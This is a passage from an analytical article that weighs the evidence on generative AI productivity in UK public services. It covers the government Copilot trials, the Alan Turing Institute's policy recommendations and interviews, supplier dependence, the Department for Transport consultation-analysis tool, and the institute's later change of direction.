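More than half of South African users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other three regions, so neither reading fits all four. South Africans made up about 31% of the generative AI users in the sample but at least half of those who reported higher expectations. More than 70% of South African users also said that AI had changed the scope of their daily work, compared with around 40% elsewhere. The survey therefore offers little sign that AI had made UK managers more demanding by early 2025.

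Workers may still have spent the time on more work. People can fill a spare half hour that way without anyone asking them to, and a question about expectations wouldn't measure that.

### What happened when departments tried Copilot

Asking people whether a tool makes them productive is a weak test, because they may mistake work that feels easier for work that takes less time. The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, went somewhat further than asking this.

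The largest trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations from September to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which the government's press release described as "nearly 2 weeks" a year. The 7,115 survey respondents estimated their own savings by picking a range, such as "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints. The trial had no comparison group. Even if accurate, the average saving is about 6% of a working day, far below the 41% of working time that Bright's team thought AI could support.

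The Department for Work and Pensions added a comparison group in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot licences and 2,535 without, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so the two groups already differed before the trial. The raw difference was 10 minutes, and it rose to 19 only when the analysts adjusted for interest in AI.

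The 19 minutes is also an average of separate estimates for eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for finding information. Someone who did all eight every day would save more than two and a half hours. Most managers would notice a saving that large, so the two groups probably differed in how they estimated their time as well as in how they spent it. Of the users who saved time, 89% put it into other work.

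In a randomised experiment, volunteers who already like AI don't bias the comparison between groups. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose either a document task or a data task, and the researchers then decided at random who could use AI. Graders did not know which group each answer came from.

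On the document task, answering questions about an insurer's annual report, the AI group scored 17% higher and took 33 minutes instead of 50. The wording of the questions may explain part of the higher score, because some participants without AI answered just "yes" or "no", which earned few marks, while the AI tool tended to produce fuller answers. On the data task, the AI group scored 12% lower and was no faster. Participants timed themselves in both tasks, and about a quarter of those who signed up dropped out.

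The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found a similar split in a much smaller study, which observed six people working with Copilot and five without it. Those with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for those without it, but they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. With so few people, differences in skill could explain a lot of this. The tools in both studies also date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the poor results with data are a weak guide to how current models perform.

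The department also collected 300 diaries in which staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. Unusually, the evaluators counted the time as a loss if the user threw away the result or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This changed the result for image generation from an hour and a half saved per task to half an hour lost.

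In the diaries, participants reported saving an average of 0.2 hours, or about 12 minutes, per email. In the observed sessions, writing emails took less than eight minutes with or without Copilot, and the difference was 13 seconds. The exercises may have been easier than real correspondence, but the gap suggests that people can greatly overestimate the time they save on small tasks.

The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. The evaluators add that they collected little data on productivity gains because these were not a key aim of the evaluation.

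## Advice to government and what became of the team

When Labour won the general election of July 2024, more than three quarters of Britons thought that most public services were in a bad state and had got worse over the previous five years. In its manifesto, the party promised "data-driven public services" but said little about what they would be. Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright tried to explain this in more detail in *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, published that year in the Political Quarterly.

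They argue that AI could make government more productive in two ways. One is "services productivity", which means handling individual decisions faster, such as whether someone can have a passport or a benefit. Their evidence is the Turing's own estimate that about 120 million transactions a year are highly automatable, so this part of the argument shares that estimate's weaknesses.

"Policy productivity" means making better decisions about what to spend money on. The UK government expected to spend over £1.2 trillion in 2024–25, so even small improvements would be worth a lot. Margetts and colleagues cite research on Colombia, which found that using data science to allocate just 10% of public funds could improve the Colombian government's performance against its targets by up to 50%. The 50% figure is a best case, and few finance ministers could move a tenth of the budget on the basis of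 a model. The article also repeats an estimate by the Tony Blair Institute and an AI company that AI could save the UK public sector £40 billion a year, though AI companies gain if governments believe such figures.

Margetts and colleagues are much less positive about the past. They accept that nobody can demonstrate major productivity gains from earlier waves of technology. Government still depends on computer systems that date from as far back as the 1970s and imitate filing cabinets. They also cite the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, which found in 2021 and 2023 that departments lacked digital skills and that generalists without the necessary expertise made most decisions about digital change. In May 2026 officials closed some AI pilots in favour of replacing old systems, which fits this diagnosis better than it fits the hopes for AI elsewhere in the article.

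### What government should build, buy and regulate

Margetts and colleagues worry most about inequality. They note that replacing workers with technology without retraining them explains 50–70% of the rise in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. Digital services can also exclude people. During the pandemic, over a million British children and their families lacked an adequate device or connection at home.

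They recommend what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls a "pro-human" direction for AI. Government should use AI to help staff with tedious work, not to make whole decisions or cut jobs. It should also spend money on getting people online and use language models to ask citizens what is wrong with services. The position is humane, but it makes the promised savings harder to find. Staff costs are a large part of public spending, so if nobody loses a job, most of the gain has to come from better or faster services, which is harder to measure.

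The article ends with five recommendations:

- a central digital body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with its own minister
- a very senior digital appointment in every large department and agency
- a unit in the central body responsible for citizens' access to digital services
- a proper effort to get guidance on generative AI to staff
- new partners to carry out research and give government independent advice

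Private suppliers would still have a role, but Margetts and colleagues consider in-house expertise essential. Their five recommendations include no new laws. To deal with bias, the researchers rely on an ethical framework like the one in existing official guidance.

The first recommendation was the easiest to follow, because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had already promised a "digital centre of government". The government's in-house AI developers, the Incubator for AI, are now part of the Government Digital Service. The last recommendation is sensible too, although it closely describes the work the authors' own programme did.

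Few of the UK workers in the 2025 survey had heard of the government's framework on generative AI, so Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues recommend sending guidance through supervisors, including it in induction and training, and attaching it to the tools people use. Supervisors are a plausible route because they are more likely than other staff to say they know the rules. Frontline workers know less about the rules than office staff do. Where employers provide no approved tool, workers are probably using consumer products, whose terms offer the least protection for a patient's or pupil's details.

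### Predictions, chatbots and forms

Bright discussed the article with his co-authors in *AI and Public Services*, an episode of the University College London podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, and gave several interviews of his own. In those interviews he was more cautious about particular technologies than the headline estimates might suggest.

Predictive tools are his main example of a mixed record. In eolas Magazine's *Harnessing AI for better public service delivery*, he lists models that forecast missed NHS appointments, identify children at risk or predict homelessness, and says that social data is hard to work with. Mistakes in these three cases have very different consequences. A wrong forecast about an appointment wastes a text message, while a wrong forecast about a child can send social workers to a family that did nothing wrong, or keep them away from one that needs help.

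The usual safeguard is to have a person approve what the software recommends. Bright told Patel and Cameron in *The future of AI in public services*, an article for the polling company Ipsos, that this needs more thought. He wanted systematic procedures for checking whether an algorithm still works as well as people believed it did when they introduced it. This is a stricter test than approving each decision, because an official who sees one case at a time can't easily notice that a model has become less accurate overall.

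He was more hopeful about chatbots. In Public First's *The Future of Public Services* (2024), he imagines chatbots that guide citizens through applications and fill in the forms, so that fewer applications fail on technicalities. This could save time for both citizens and government, since a failed application usually leads to a second one. However, a chatbot that fills in a form can do more damage than one that answers a question, because the applicant may sign a false statement.

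Bright told eolas Magazine that "setting up a chatbot is easy" but that making sure it always gives the right answer is extremely difficult. The government's experience with its own chatbot supports this. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the first prototype dates from July 2023, and the team began opening up access more widely almost three years later, in May 2026, after live pilots and user testing. It took this long even though the chatbot's job is simpler than completing a benefit claim. The chatbot searches the government's website for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer.

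Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that internal research suggested the chatbot could answer up to half of routine enquiries. Like the Turing's figure of 41% of working time, this is an estimate of what AI could do. The number of calls after the launch would be better evidence, if combined with data on whether people got the right answer.

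Bright also said that government should assume these systems will sometimes fail and prepare ways to put things right for the people affected. He thought that anyone talking to a chatbot deserved to know it, and called a system that marginalises vulnerable people "dangerous". In September 2026 the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, published a critical report on accountability and human rights in the public sector's use of AI. Bright had already accepted the general point that people need protection when AI goes wrong, but he and his co-authors were fairly vague about who would enforce it. An ethical framework sets out how officials should behave, but it doesn't give a citizen whose claim was wrongly refused legal grounds to challenge the decision.

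He also had a practical reason to care about public opinion. If the public decide they don't want a technology, he told Patel and Cameron, "good luck making that technology happen." Ipsos had found people fairly comfortable with AI that improves traffic flow or detects disease early, but more negative about its use in exams, treatment recommendations and decisions on welfare support. Yet Bright's form-filling chatbot might be most useful for benefit claims, so the government would have to explain clearly that it only helps with the claim and does not decide it.

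The interviews are not entirely reliable. eolas Magazine quotes Bright as saying that nearly a third of respondents in schools used generative AI daily, but in the 2023 survey, 31% was the share of school staff who used it at all.

Bright told Public First that government must take care not to create more work for civil servants, and should use the time AI saves for something more valuable than "increasing bureaucratic requirements". Two years later, Esnaashari and colleagues turned this warning into a recommendation that employers track workload and wellbeing as well as output.

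### Dependence on a few suppliers

Bright and colleagues ended their paper on the 2023 survey by asking whether government would in future rely on a few large technology companies for generative AI or invest in its own models. The follow-up paper calls the question more pressing, because ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini now dominate public sector use. Individual workers, rather than their employers, mostly chose these tools, so no department weighed up the resulting dependence.

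Public First favours wider use of open models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to download. A hospital could run one on its own computers, keep patient data there and adapt the model to its needs. Suppliers would also find it harder to lock the hospital in, as has happened with older public sector IT contracts. These are real advantages, but Public First worked on the report with the trade association techUK and with Meta, which makes the Llama family of open models. The report compares Llama's prices favourably with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It quotes Bright on forms and workload, so his appearance there is not an endorsement of open models.

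Meta has also provided $1 million for a scheme, run by the Turing, in which AI specialists spend a year in government building open-source tools. The institute's chief executive, George Williamson, says the UK needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*). Later that month the institute advertised a permanent post in "sovereign language modelling" with a salary of up to £115,000 (The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*), a small sum compared with the billions that the leading AI companies spend.

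### Trying it at the Department for Transport

The team's best chance to put its ideas into practice came from the official review of public service productivity that also produced the 41% estimate. Turing researchers interviewed senior civil servants at the Department for Transport to find work that was frequent and repetitive. The UK Statistics Authority said in March 2025 that the researchers and the department had then chosen two processes that generative AI might soon speed up.

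The first was answering staff questions about recruitment. The department would build a chatbot that drew on its human resources policies, and the Turing would evaluate it. The second was finding information for ministers' letters, policy briefs and urgent questions from Parliament. The Turing would build a prototype that searched a large and varied collection of policy documents and pointed officials to the relevant ones.

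These were plans, and there appears to be no published evaluation of either tool, so it is unclear whether both were finished or how well they worked.

A third tool, built to help the Department for Transport analyse responses to public consultations, is much better documented. The department runs about 55 consultations a year, some of which attract hundreds of thousands of responses, and reading them can take months. Three Turing researchers (Anton Poletaev, John Francis and Saba Esnaashari) and their colleagues at the department built the tool and describe it in the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). Bright appears in the acknowledgements. He had also advised on an earlier study of public attitudes to using AI in this way, Thinks Insight's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence*, in which people stressed the need for human oversight.

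The tool first runs language models over the responses several times to propose a list of themes, such as "tickets cost too much". Officials then read a sample of the responses and correct the list. Finally, the models mark the themes in every response, and a theme counts only if most of the models agree.

The researchers tested the tool in blind tests and in live consultations. In the blind tests, which covered 11 questions and 9,100 responses, neither the software nor the human analysts saw the other's work. The tool found about 75% of the themes that the analysts had found. It scored 0.75 for matching themes to responses on F₁, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lower when themes are missed or wrongly assigned. In live consultations the figures were 90% and 0.93.

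The blind results are the better guide to accuracy. In the live consultations, officials started from the tool's output and changed only what they disagreed with, so its answers probably influenced theirs. People also disagree with each other about themes, so a perfect score is unrealistic. Where the researchers could make the comparison, the tool's answers generally matched those of human analysts at least as well as the analysts' answers matched each other.

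The researchers found no systematic differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but this is only partly reassuring. The test used volunteers from Prolific, of whom only seven had no formal qualifications and 11 were aged 70 or over. It also covered only the matching of themes to responses, so it would not have shown if the models had left out a concern that mainly affects older bus passengers when they first drew up the list of themes.

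The Department for Transport estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, and that it saved £0.5 million and about 15,000 hours over its first four consultations. These rough estimates assume that people would otherwise have rigorously analysed every response. The evaluation notes that government sometimes analyses only a sample when a consultation is very large, in which case nobody would have worked some of the hours counted as saved. Reading every response still benefits the people who wrote in, but that benefit is separate from saving money.

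Even so, this is a more convincing application of Bright's ideas than the 84% or 41% figures. The researchers picked one tedious task, kept people in charge of the step where judgement matters most, and published the tool's errors. Officials took an average of 160 minutes to review themes for every 100 responses they read, and some found that the tool had misread a respondent's sentiment or reported themes that nobody had raised.

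The tool also shows how hard it is to avoid dependence on suppliers. It runs on Gemini through Google's cloud platform. The developers found that small changes in their instructions to the models affected the results, and that they had to revise the instructions and retest the system whenever they moved to a new version of a model. A supplier's upgrade therefore makes work for the department, even if the new model is better.

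The Incubator for AI has built its own tool for the same job, called Consult. The Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and that the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027. With two tools, the government could try two approaches, but it will probably not want to maintain both indefinitely.

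### The institute changes direction

In July 2025 Kyle, the minister whose digital centre the Political Quarterly article had welcomed, wrote to the Turing asking it to focus on defence and national security. Margetts had stopped running the Public Policy Programme in June, and Dorobantu also left. The institute closed, completed or spun out 78 projects. That figure includes projects that had simply finished, so it does not show how much work the institute cut.

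The turmoil led some critics to call for the Turing to be wound down. By November 2026 its position looked safer, after a midterm review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

Public policy is no longer prominent in the institute's work. In spring 2026 its website listed defence and national security, environment and sustainability, health, and fundamental research as its four main research areas. The Public Policy Programme still had its own pages, but the newest item on the institute's *Public policy impacts* page dated from February 2025. Some of the work still came out after the change of direction, including the evaluation of the Department for Transport's consultation tool, which the department published in December 2025.

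The programme's current status is unclear. Esnaashari and colleagues' November 2026 paper on the multi-country survey gives the programme as an affiliation for four of its five authors. However, the survey took place in March 2025, and researchers often list the place where they did the work even if they have since left.

Bright is the exception, as the paper lists him only at pattrn.ai, in the UK, while it lists Sippy at both pattrn.ai and the Turing. It is unclear what pattrn.ai does or when Bright moved there. He still held his Turing post when Public First published its report in October 2024, so he must have left within the following two years.
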